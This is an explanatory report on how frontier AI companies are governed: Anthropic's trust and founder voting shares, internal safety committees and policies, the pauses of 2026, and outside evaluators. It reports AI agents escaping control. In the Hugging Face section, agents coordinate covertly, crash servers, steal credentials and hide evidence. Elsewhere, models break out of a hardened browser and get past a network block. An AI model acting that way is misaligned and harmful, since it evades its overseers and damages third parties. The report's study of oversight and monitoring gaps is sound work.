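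If Mowshowitz is right, the founders and their staff now hold the failsafe. Outside investors could no longer threaten the trustees on their own, which would answer one objection to the 2023 design. But the executives could overrule the trustees who indirectly oversee them, and only the employees could stop them. Fried and Reiter's reason for preferring Anthropic would no longer apply. The exact terms were secret in 2024 but are now public, because a listed company has to publish its certificate of incorporation. Anthropic could still make the terms easier for shareholders to follow by stating in one sentence whose votes, and how many, can take away each of the trust's powers.

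The company has also planned for the Class T stock passing to another holder. According to The Standard, directors would still have to follow the certificate's provisions on public benefit, even if the new holder had no duty to the mission. But directors of a public benefit corporation have wide freedom in how they balance profit against purpose, so a new holder could choose directors who strike a different balance.

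### A disputed delay

Suppose Anthropic's staff have planned twelve weeks of tests for a new model. After four weeks, Amodei wants to release it because a rival is close, and his co-founders agree. The directors chosen by the trust want to finish the remaining eight weeks of tests.

1. **The directors have to know.** Under Anthropic's safety policy, executives normally decide and the board hears afterwards. If nobody tells the directors in time, the founders win without a vote.
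2. **The board votes.** The founders' 50.1 per cent counts for nothing here, because it applies to votes of shareholders. The trust's directors are a majority, and if they stay together they can order the delay. The margin may be thin. On a board of seven with four trust directors, the founders would need to persuade only one. Mowshowitz also notes that one of the trust's seats is "trickier" than the rest.
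3. **The founders call on their votes as shareholders.** They can replace the directors whom the trust did not elect, but those directors are already the minority. They cannot remove the trust's directors this way, so the delay holds.
4. **The chief executive resists.** He might order the release anyway or keep reopening the question. The trust cannot dismiss him, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains, but the board can. It would then face the problem that defeated OpenAI's directors in 2023, since the engineers and the cloud companies would have to go along with it.
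5. **The founders appeal to the trustees.** Only the trustees can replace the directors who ordered the delay. They might do so if they thought the directors had panicked. If they refuse, the delay still holds.
6. **The founders try to change the rules.** If Mowshowitz is right, they win this step when enough employees join them. If he is wrong, they need whatever other votes the certificate requires, or the trustees' consent.

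The trust's side can win every step before the last, provided that its directors are informed, united and willing to dismiss a founder. The last step, a vote, matters less for a single delay, because calling it and collecting the employees' support would take weeks, and most of the tests would be over by then. It matters far more in a lasting conflict, such as one over whether to train a much more powerful system at all. The trustees would also know from the start that such a vote was possible, and might choose milder directors to avoid provoking it.

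Much would therefore depend on the employees. Mowshowitz reports that their Class E votes are almost entirely proportional to the shares they have pledged to charity. Those with the most votes would tend to have large stakes and a strong belief in doing good, and some might be more cautious than the founders. But an employee who has pledged shares worth $10 million can see a higher share price as more money for malaria nets, so even a generous person has a motive to favour the release. She also works for the founders. OpenAI's staff sided with their chief executive in 2023, although many had joined an organisation with a charitable mission.

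Getting founders and employees to agree is still harder than having one man decide alone. If the employees' consent is necessary, and if they vote in secret after hearing the directors' reasons, they could be a useful check on the founders. Mowshowitz adds that the Class E shares expire when the Class F share does, so the employees would lose this role once the founders were gone.

### "Distinctly equipped" stewards

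Anthropic's filing calls the seven co-founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. They may well be, since they know the technology and left OpenAI in 2020 partly over how to develop it safely. But the imaginary chief executive who cut his tests to four weeks believed the same of himself. This is a claim about the founders' character and judgement, and a company they run is making it to support giving them votes that nobody else can outweigh.

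The filing's description of a "low-ego, truth-seeking environment" has the same weakness. An investor cannot test it before buying shares, and one who later found it false could not use her votes to do anything about it.

Spreading the power among seven founders helps only if they make different mistakes. In a hypothetical example, if each founder independently has a 10 per cent chance of approving a release that ought to wait, the chance that four or more of the seven approve it is about 0.3 per cent. If self-serving rationalization raises each founder's chance to 60 per cent, the chance of a wrong majority rises to about 71 per cent. That is worse than leaving the decision to any one of them, because a majority vote magnifies whichever way most of its members lean.

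The founders' errors are unlikely to be independent. All seven left the same company in the same year, two are brother and sister, and they have stayed together since. Their long agreement could mean they are good at resolving disputes, or that they share the same assumptions. Founder LLC also has no member whose job is to doubt the others. Even Benjamin Mann, who has worked at Anthropic since January 2021 and is often called a co-founder, is not a member.

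Founders also have some say in choosing directors. Because the trust elects most of the board, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules and doesn't need a nominating committee made up only of independent directors. It used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and co-founder and the chief executive's sister, on the committee. An independent trust's control of the board has therefore made room for a founder on the committee, though the trustees can still elect whomever they like to the board seats they fill.

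The founders have nonetheless given up the power to choose most of the directors. Whether they can take it back depends on the disputed amendment terms. If doing so requires the employees' votes, the founders are constrained by people who work for them, which is a stronger check than a promise but much weaker than independent oversight. The trust will constrain the company's leaders most after the founders leave, because their successors will have no Class F stock with which to counter it. That timing fits Seip's remark that people in politics want to bind others, never themselves, though the remark is too harsh here because the founders have also limited their own power.

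Anthropic therefore relies most on its founders' character when shareholders vote. For board decisions it relies on the trust, and so on the character of five trustees, who at least gain no money or influence over the technology from a hasty release.

### Founder control as a shield against investors

The best case for the Class F share is that somebody has to control the votes the trust does not have. Shareholders approve mergers and elect the remaining directors. If funds that cared only about returns held a majority of those votes, they could fill the minority seats with people who pressed for speed. They could also accept an offer from a buyer with no interest in safety, a danger Hart and Zingales describe in their story of the polluting bidder. The founders' votes make such a takeover much harder. Anthropic discloses in its prospectus that these votes could hinder an unwanted merger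 or tender offer, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*.

A listed AI company will probably face strong financial pressure. Mint puts all of Anthropic's long-term purchase commitments and leases, mostly for computing, at $900.9 billion, of which about half falls due by 2030. Anthropic would still owe these payments during a pause, and shareholders would have good reason to complain. In its filing, the company warns them that it may make decisions against their financial interests, even in the long term. A founder with secure votes can make such a decision without fear of being removed.

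This structure protects the founders from shareholders' votes, but it does not stop the share price from falling, and a low price makes it harder to raise money and to keep staff who are paid in shares. The founders are also investors. Each planned to sell about 3.4 million shares in the listing, worth $250 million at the expected price of $74, and keeps a far larger holding. Their charitable pledges are not legally binding.

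Investors also don't always push for speed. At Meta, activist shareholders spent years raising child safety at annual meetings, and the company resisted them. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about it, The Straits Times reports. Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes, so the shareholders asking for more caution could not have outvoted him, even with the support of all the others. The Class F share would protect Anthropic's founders in the same way if shareholders wanted a slower release than the founders did.

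Meta is the clearest example of founder control. Zuckerberg's special shares carry ten votes each, and his voting majority lets him choose the whole board that could dismiss him. The directors can advise him firmly, but he can replace them. SpaceX, which owns xAI, also concentrated power in Musk when it went public. Neither company has a body like the trust, with its own right to choose directors, to check its founder's decisions about AI models.

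Lichtenberg also compares Anthropic's share structure with that of the New York Times Company, where a family trust controls the class of shares that elects most of the directors. That arrangement has protected the newspaper's independence from outside investors for decades, but the family is protecting its own inheritance. Anthropic's trustees have no inherited stake and no shares, which makes them more disinterested than the family and possibly less willing to endure a long fight.

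On paper, Anthropic's chief executive is easier to stop than Zuckerberg or Musk. He needs the support of three co-founders to win a shareholders' vote, and he cannot choose the majority of his board. If Meta's or SpaceX's board objected to a release, its founder could replace the directors, whereas Anthropic's founders would first have to persuade the trustees or, if Mowshowitz is right, their employees. The trust and the founders have not yet had a public conflict that would test this structure.

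## Safety committees and safety policies inside the companies

The OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's trust act through directors, who can intervene in a safety test or a training run only if somebody tells them about it. Inside a company, a safety team may advise the leaders, an officer or committee may be able to block them, and a written policy may specify in advance when the company has to stop.

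### Teams that can only advise

In July 2023 OpenAI created a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Sutskever and Jan Leike led it. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then, to use over four years. Both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining researchers to other groups. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported at the time that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power.

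OpenAI's Superalignment team did research and never had a veto over releases, so disbanding it removed no formal check. But OpenAI's leaders appointed the team's heads, paid its staff and controlled the computers it needed. They could overrule the team by withholding computing power they had promised. The public heard the side of Jan Leike, who co-led the team, only because he quit. He was not a neutral witness, since he soon joined Anthropic, a competitor.

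OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group takes part in decisions more regularly. OpenAI describes it as a group of company leaders from different departments, so its members work for the people they advise. If those people reject a recommendation, the company does not have to tell the public.

Google DeepMind also relies on internal councils, which Google funds and can overrule. Under DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, bodies such as the AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, review the company's response when a model comes close to a dangerous capability.

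After Google bought DeepMind in 2014, DeepMind's founders sought more independence from Google. They negotiated for years over a separate legal structure, because they thought no single company should control powerful AI. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks. DeepMind was not a charity, so no attorney general could take the founders' side, and they had only persuasion and the threat of leaving. Independence would have protected DeepMind from Google's commercial pressure, but it would also have freed Hassabis from the people who could dismiss him, unless the new structure included a strong board.

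### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

Later in May 2024, OpenAI set up a Safety and Security Committee, which began with a 90-day review of the company's safety practices. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Forms Safety Committee as It Trains New Frontier Model*, Altman led it with the directors Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman, and it could only make recommendations to the full board. Jakub Pachocki, by then chief scientist, and the head of security also sat on it, according to the Express Tribune's *OpenAI sets up safety committee as it starts training new model*, so Altman was reviewing his own management alongside people who worked for him.

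He left the committee that September. Fortune (2024) reported that the committee gained the authority to supervise safety evaluations and delay launches. Zico Kolter became its chair, and the other members were D'Angelo, Seligman and the retired general Paul Nakasone. OpenAI described the new power less clearly, stating that the committee would oversee launches "along with the full board", which leaves open whether the board could approve a release the committee had refused. In the worked comparison, letting a leader take refused cases to a second reviewer turned a small gain into a loss.

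The 2025 memorandum with California gave the committee its own approval right, though OpenAI has not published the contract behind it. In an interview carried by Fortune (2025), Kolter said the committee's remit covers "the entire swath of safety and security issues", not only existential dangers.

The Foundation's board chooses the committee's members, who now include Christiano. They work part-time, and the company's leaders brief them. According to Not For Private Gain, a non-public agreement requires OpenAI Group to supply the Foundation with staff and resources free of charge. The company therefore pays for its own supervision, as the factories in Gujarat did before the reform.

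Kolter's testimony in Musk's lawsuit is the best evidence that the committee has any effect. He said that, besides the two delays it formally requested, the committee had often asked for more data before its final review, which had delayed other models too. Rosenbacke and colleagues would also count these less formal cases. The public learned of the delays only because Musk, a competitor, sued. Kolter reported no pushback, but he did not say which models he meant, how long they waited or whether Altman had wanted to release them sooner. Leaders may have accepted the delays because they respect the committee, or because it never asked for anything expensive.

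### Anthropic's scaling officer and board committee

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has more say over decisions than any of OpenAI's advisers, because under Anthropic's policy the officer and Amodei make the final decision together, which gives the officer a veto if the two must agree.

The officer is a paid employee, which would normally make a refusal risky. But the first two people to hold the post, Sam McCandlish and then Jared Kaplan, were both co-founders. A co-founder has his own fortune and a vote in Founder LLC, so Amodei cannot easily intimidate him. However, he has the same stake in the company's success and has probably shared Amodei's assumptions for years, so he is less likely to see a reason to refuse.

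*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of twelve AI companies. Anthropic scored 75 per cent for having a dedicated executive risk officer, three other companies scored 25 per cent, and the median score was zero. The scores are based on what companies have written down, so they cannot show whether a risk officer would ever oppose a decision.

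Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee. Its members are Vas Narasimhan of Novartis and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to KSL. Neither is a founder, and KSL doesn't mention any power to stop a release. Like the rest of the board, they would normally hear of a safety decision only after it was made, and they would learn that the scaling officer had objected only if somebody told them.

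### Policies that fix the stopping point in advance

In a written safety policy, a company's leaders try to bind themselves by deciding what would make them stop, before they have a product ready to release. In Elster's terms, most of these policies are vows, because the company can rewrite them. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, adds a weak external constraint. It requires large developers to publish a safety policy, and they can be fined up to $1 million each time they violate it. That is a small amount for a company of Anthropic's size, and Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what counts as a violation.

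Researchers scored the twelve safety policies on 65 criteria drawn partly from aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries. Anthropic came first with 34 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54 per cent, so companies could close much of the gap without new science. Many policies use phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development, and often leave unclear who makes the final decision.

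In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to stop scaling up its models, or delay releasing them, whenever it could not meet its own safety requirements. It allowed an exception for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe, and promised to consult governments before using the exception. In the 2024 version, it added that it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protections, because Anthropic's own addition to the risk would then be small.

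Version 3.0, of February 2026, dropped the general promise to pause. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In less than three years, the exception had expanded from covering a rogue state to covering a careless rival, and then to covering the industry's normal condition, since few companies in a close race have such a lead.

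Anthropic replaced the promise mainly because of its argument against pausing while other companies continued. It also argued that no company could meet some of the strictest security requirements without government help. It now publishes regular risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals instead.

A clause OpenAI published in April 2025 allows it to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI promises to first confirm that the danger has changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and determine that overall risk will not rise much. It also promises to stay more protective than the rival. Outsiders can easily check only the public acknowledgment. OpenAI judges most of the rest, including whether the rival's safeguards are comparable.

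If several companies have such clauses, one careless release could weaken safeguards at all of them. The others could each lower their safeguards to just above the new minimum, and the next company to cut further would set a lower minimum. Stelling and colleagues warn that safeguards can weaken collectively in this way when companies measure their risk against competitors. OpenAI and Anthropic can each make a reasonable argument for their own clause, but the clauses together could leave the industry with weaker safeguards than either company wanted.

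For models that reach the "Critical" level, its most dangerous category, OpenAI's policy requires safeguards during development as well as at release, even if OpenAI never plans to release the model. Not For Private Gain points out that the policy specified no safeguards for that level, because OpenAI intended to write them before any model reached it. In September 2026, OpenAI declared that a model called Astra had reached that level in cybersecurity. It still had not updated the policy, so it chose Astra's safeguards when it already had a model to release.

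In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with SB 53 and European rules. Not For Private Gain calls it a "watered-down version" of the first policy. The framework omits the commitment to stop developing a Critical model and mostly covers models that outsiders use. OpenAI risks penalties under SB 53 for breaking the commitments in this second document, so its legally enforceable promises are the narrower ones. That might be ordinary legal caution, because if the state fines companies for breaking promises, their lawyers will advise them to promise less.

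### Learning and rationalization

A safety policy that nobody could revise would preserve every early mistake, and the people who wrote the first policies had never seen a model like Astra. But a chief executive who wants to shorten a test can revise the policy first and then truthfully say that he followed it. Outsiders cannot know his motives, but they can examine how and when he changed the policy.

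| | Suggests learning | Suggests rationalization |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | No pending decision depends on the change | The change comes just before the rule would delay a product |
| Direction | Some revisions make the policy stricter | Every revision makes it looser |
| Evidence | The company publishes what it found and what would make it change back | It cites rivals or "experience" without details |
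| Wording | Outsiders can check the new rule as easily as the old one | "May consider" replaces a date or a threshold |
| Approval | Someone who gains nothing from the release agrees | Only the people whom the rule would have stopped agree |

The test in the second row is based on Yudkowsky's complaint about people who have outgrown their ethics. If an honest company's revisions were equally likely to tighten or loosen its policy, five revisions in a row would all loosen it about 3 per cent of the time (0.5⁵). But an honest company whose first policy was far too strict could produce the same run, so the run is a reason to ask questions, not to conclude that the company is dishonest. Outsiders also need a list of the changes to count them. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened without clear justification, and argue that without such lists outsiders can't easily tell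 adaptation from weakening.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety policy has a mixed record. The company changed its promise to pause before the promise required it to, which is a good sign, and it added new reports. But its argument about rivals relied on a situation that it admitted had not yet arisen, and outsiders will find it harder to check whether a company has "a significant lead" than whether a safeguard is missing. The imaginary chief executive also used this argument to cut his test short. The argument may still be correct, and Anthropic did at least give the trust a say in the cases where it relies on the argument most.

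### The breach of Hugging Face

Neither a veto nor a policy helps if the staff don't recognise a reason to use it. Not For Private Gain gives the sequence of events at OpenAI in 2026:

- On 12 May, AI agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart began communicating on an improvised message board, which a team noticed that month.
- On 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation. They advised that stopping it "was not required".
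- On 4 July, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI repaired it and resumed the evaluations three days later.
- Over a weekend in mid-July, about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face, taking more than 17,000 separate actions. They stole internal credentials and copied private code.
- On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed the attack, and only then did OpenAI realise that its own models were responsible. It said so publicly on 21 July.

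OpenAI had software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not run it on these evaluations. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had concentrated its monitoring on what it thought riskiest, such as models its staff were already using.

Nothing in this sequence shows Altman or anyone else overruling a safety team. The closest thing to a decision not to stop was the advice of 27 June, which came from the responders themselves. In the complaint filed by the California Department of Justice, Bonta alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" the signs. The difference is important for this report because a better monitoring system might prevent the honest error of missing the signs, but staff who saw them and found a reason to carry on may have been rationalizing, and they would need someone else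 to stop them.

It is unclear whether OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee knew of the earlier escapes. Its best-known power is to halt releases, but OpenAI had not released the models behind this attack, so a committee that reviewed only finished products would have acted too late to prevent it.

On 27 June, responders needed a reason to stop an activity. OpenAI then made pausing the default when they are unsure. If its monitoring flags a probable breach of a critical boundary, the system alerts the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. ITHome, a Chinese technology site, reports that staff can now cut off a model's further output in research work within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

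This is close to the short emergency stop that Rosenbacke and colleagues recommend, except that OpenAI's own staff decide when to restart. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covers. The company tightened its rules despite this expense, which is a sign of learning, though it did so after another company had suffered the damage.

### The pauses and withheld releases of 2026

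OpenAI and Anthropic both held work back during the year.

| Date in 2026 | What the company held back | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners | The model's skill at finding software flaws |
| Late July | OpenAI stopped research runs in which models could execute code or reach the internet | The Hugging Face breach |
| August | OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and held its largest run until 28 August | The breach, and early evidence about Astra |
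| August to 3 September | OpenAI paused much work on Astra and delayed parts of its release | Astra's hacking ability |
| August | Anthropic halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused some riskier training for several weeks | Break-ins by its own models |
| From 20 September | OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days | A model in training got past a network block |
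| 28 September | OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra | The model fell short of safety requirements |

The two delays that Kolter described may belong on this list, but he gave no dates.

OpenAI's August and September statements describe only what "we" did, without naming any individual or mentioning the Safety and Security Committee. If the company followed its usual procedure, the advisory group made recommendations and OpenAI's leaders accepted them. Under Anthropic's policy, Amodei and the scaling officer make such decisions. Nothing in the accounts of these seven cases indicates that anybody overruled a leader, and it is unclear whether anybody tried.

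The evidence is best documented for Astra. On 7 August OpenAI concluded from its own evaluation that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level of cyber capability, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Until then that threshold "had remained theoretical", according to Business Standard's *OpenAI says upcoming Astra model requires stronger safety guardrails*. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, reports that testers saw the model break out of a hardened web browser and take control of the computer running it.

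OpenAI's case for releasing Astra anyway depended on the model's behaviour. In simulations based on the July breach, an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to attack forbidden targets in 56 per cent of tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI also restricted Astra's most advanced hacking skills to a small group of testers and, according to its *Safety overview* (2026), released the model on 3 September. The test results are encouraging, but OpenAI designed, ran and interpreted the tests itself.

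The reasons for withholding GPT-6.1 Astra are less detailed. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the company has "an extremely high bar in terms of safety and alignment" for models it ships to users. The article adds that the news came a day before OpenAI's annual developers' conference. This timing suggests that OpenAI wasn't only trying to look careful, since it could have chosen a less disruptive time to do that.

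On the same day, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full "safety cases", the evidence-based arguments that other dangerous industries use, an "aspirational north star". The proposal would move scrutiny from release back to training, where the July and September incidents began. OpenAI was still writing the rules, so it had not yet said who could reject an inadequate document.

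These cases show that both companies will sometimes give up time and money for safety, which counts against the most cynical view of their leaders. They are much weaker evidence that anyone can check those leaders. Most of the cases followed an embarrassing incident or a striking test result, when stopping was also the easiest decision to defend, and in September Altman had publicly endorsed Amodei's call for a slower pace. If a leader stops because he agrees with the evidence, that doesn't show that anyone could have stopped him if he had disagreed. OpenAI's committee is the only check for which there is some public evidence that it has used its power, and that evidence comes from Kolter's testimony.

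### Staff who refuse or report

When leaders and committees miss a danger, an engineer may still notice it. Rosenbacke and colleagues want AI companies to protect that engineer from punishment, as Toyota protects any worker who pulls the "andon cord" to stop the production line. OpenAI's 30-minute rule is a limited version, since it requires some staff to pause certain work. An engineer who thinks the whole project is a mistake has no comparable way to stop it.

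An employee can object inside the company, but that may be risky. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on the Superalignment team, sent OpenAI's directors a memo about weak security. The company dismissed him in April 2024, and he says the memo was a major reason. OpenAI denies that the concerns he raised led to his departure. Outsiders cannot tell which account is right, and colleagues deciding whether to write their own memos could not be sure either.

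In May 2024 Vox revealed that departing OpenAI employees had to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. Altman said OpenAI had never taken anyone's shares back and that he was embarrassed by the clause, and the company released former staff from these promises. Anthropic then acknowledged that some of its exit agreements had contained non-disparagement terms and said it was removing them.

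SB 53 now bars frontier developers in California from punishing certain employees for telling the authorities, or a manager with power to investigate, that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial catastrophic danger. Large developers must also offer an anonymous way to report such concerns internally, and share the reports with directors at least every quarter. This could help a board that depends on its chief executive for information. But the protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the gravest safety incidents. A programmer on another team who finds the same problem would have to rely on general whistleblower law. A quarterly report could also reach the board after a four-week test had ended and the model was on sale.

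Staff who disagree with a company's whole direction mostly choose between speaking out and leaving. In September 2026, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and accused the laboratories of "gambling with our lives". His colleague Hubinger stayed, but said publicly that month that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). It is to Anthropic's credit that he could say this and keep his job, but the company was not obliged to change anything in response to either man's warning.

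An employee might also confide in an outside evaluator. OpenAI began admitting some evaluators to its offices and systems in November 2026, but those from Apollo Research may speak freely only with staff OpenAI has approved beforehand. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, which reproduces an NPR report. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to meet other employees. An engineer who wanted to complain about her managers would still have to let the company know she was doing so.

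## Oversight from outside the company

Apollo Research's evaluators work inside OpenAI because OpenAI invited them, whereas a regulator does not need an invitation. An outside body's powers depend on its position. From weakest to strongest, they may include seeing what a company is doing, publishing findings, demanding an answer, imposing a fine, and stopping a release. The stronger powers depend on the first, since a regulator cannot fine a company for something it never learns about.

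### Amodei's proposal

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued in September that AI companies must improve their models more slowly, because AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the whole internet through a network of hijacked computers. He wanted companies to leave enough time for safety work, and outsiders to confirm that the companies had done it. He did not propose to halt training.

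His plan has three steps. Each frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with lasting, employee-level access. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Democratic governments would also try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

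The other two steps depend heavily on the evaluators. If two companies promise to slow down, each needs to know whether the other is keeping its promise. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei wants evaluators to check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims to. Such an evaluator would probably notice if a chief executive cut a safety test from twelve weeks to four.

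Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, and Altman promised the same access at OpenAI that day. Musk replied "Dario is right" but made no commitment, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*.

Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside large banks. But a bank supervisor works for a public agency that can order the bank to change, and the bank cannot choose or remove her. Anthropic concedes that the comparison is imperfect, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

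### What the companies have granted so far

Amodei had said that evaluators should publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence". Yet as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to competitors. Anthropic replied that this account did not describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports.

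Anthropic then agreed to better terms with METR, a nonprofit that tests whether AI systems could cause catastrophes. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had desks, company hardware and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly dispute without revealing the redacted material.

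METR also takes no money from AI companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. That removes the worst feature of the old audits in Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own auditors. But Anthropic still chose METR, and METR cannot stop a release.

Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and pays for its evaluation work. The two companies already ran a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* cites an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued against this kind of tie. Accenture is too large to depend on one client, but publishing harsh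 criticism would still put its partnership with Anthropic at risk.

OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the assessment, they may see unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but finds the terms well short of Altman's pledge:

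- Apollo's team of six will stay for four months. Transluce's first assessment lasts six weeks, and it may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- METR's first assessment covers one large training run, although METR had proposed a broad survey of misbehaviour.
- Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.
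- None of the four has the job of checking whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

A shortened safety test could therefore escape all four. The evaluators also cannot read staff messages on Slack, as the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx complained in an NPR report. OpenAI answered that nobody has yet set standards for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships. A pilot is a reasonable way to begin, but this one falls short of the employee-like access Altman had promised, because an employee without Slack who could talk freely only to approved colleagues would get little done.

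Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also regard the agreements as a retreat. All three had worked closely with METR on its inquiry into the Hugging Face breach. They know the company well but have a grievance against it.

### The inquiry into the Hugging Face breach

That inquiry is the best test so far of what invited outsiders can achieve. Two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI, published their findings on 26 August as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

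OpenAI set the terms on which outside researchers could read its agents' logs, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. The researchers could read the logs only in OpenAI's offices. OpenAI first invited them for two days, then asked them back twice, for six days in total. They did not learn how the agents had organised themselves until the last day.

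OpenAI gave the investigators more than 1,000 very long transcripts. Even working twelve hours a day and doing nothing else, three people would have had about 13 minutes for each, so the investigators used AI models to read them, including models similar to those under investigation. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, called the AI analysis "very credulous", because the agents' own reasoning often swayed it.

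The detailed inquiry covered one week of a two-month incident. It left out the agents' break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure. Redwood's chief executive, Buck Shlegeris, thinks that break-in is probably more important for judging how serious the incident was and whether OpenAI is fixing the problem. OpenAI's report covered the whole period in less depth.

A few weeks earlier, METR had called for a much fuller investigation than six days of reading logs. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, it wanted outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data to find out why the agents misbehaved, as well as what they did.

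The investigators also needed OpenAI's goodwill if they wanted to return. They wrote in a footnote to their report that their work depends on "strong working relationships with companies". This gave them a reason to be tactful, but the 91-page report still described agents hiding evidence and urging one another to sacrifice themselves for the group. Without the report, the public would have had to rely mainly on OpenAI's account of its own failure.

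Evaluators with better access would still face the limits of testing. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to learn much from tests about how a model behaves outside them. Evaluators can catch a company breaking its own rules more reliably than they can certify that a model is safe.

### The White House Accord

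On 29 September 2026 Donald Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to four layers of control, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes in full. Each company will monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", and appoint an independent committee of directors. The committee will receive the auditors' reports and "ensure any issues identified are remediated".

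The accord is voluntary, and it doesn't create a government-appointed auditor or prescribe a common method of testing, as Business Standard points out. Companies can therefore choose auditors who suit them. The committee has the strongest formal role, but its actual power depends on the rest of the company's structure. At Meta, for example, Zuckerberg has enough votes to replace any director who insists on an expensive remedy.

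The accord at least commits Meta and xAI, which had promised less than Anthropic and OpenAI. The signatories also plan to meet to write common standards, and they accept that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law later.

OpenAI has since said that its November agreements support its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz notes that the company did not mention Altman's stronger pledge of 12 September, and worries that it is backing away from that pledge. If he is right, the accord's weak common standard has given OpenAI a respectable way to do less than Altman promised.

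### What the law requires

The European Union has the strongest powers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act of 2024 against providers of general-purpose AI models. It can demand documents, test a model and access its source code. It can also require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

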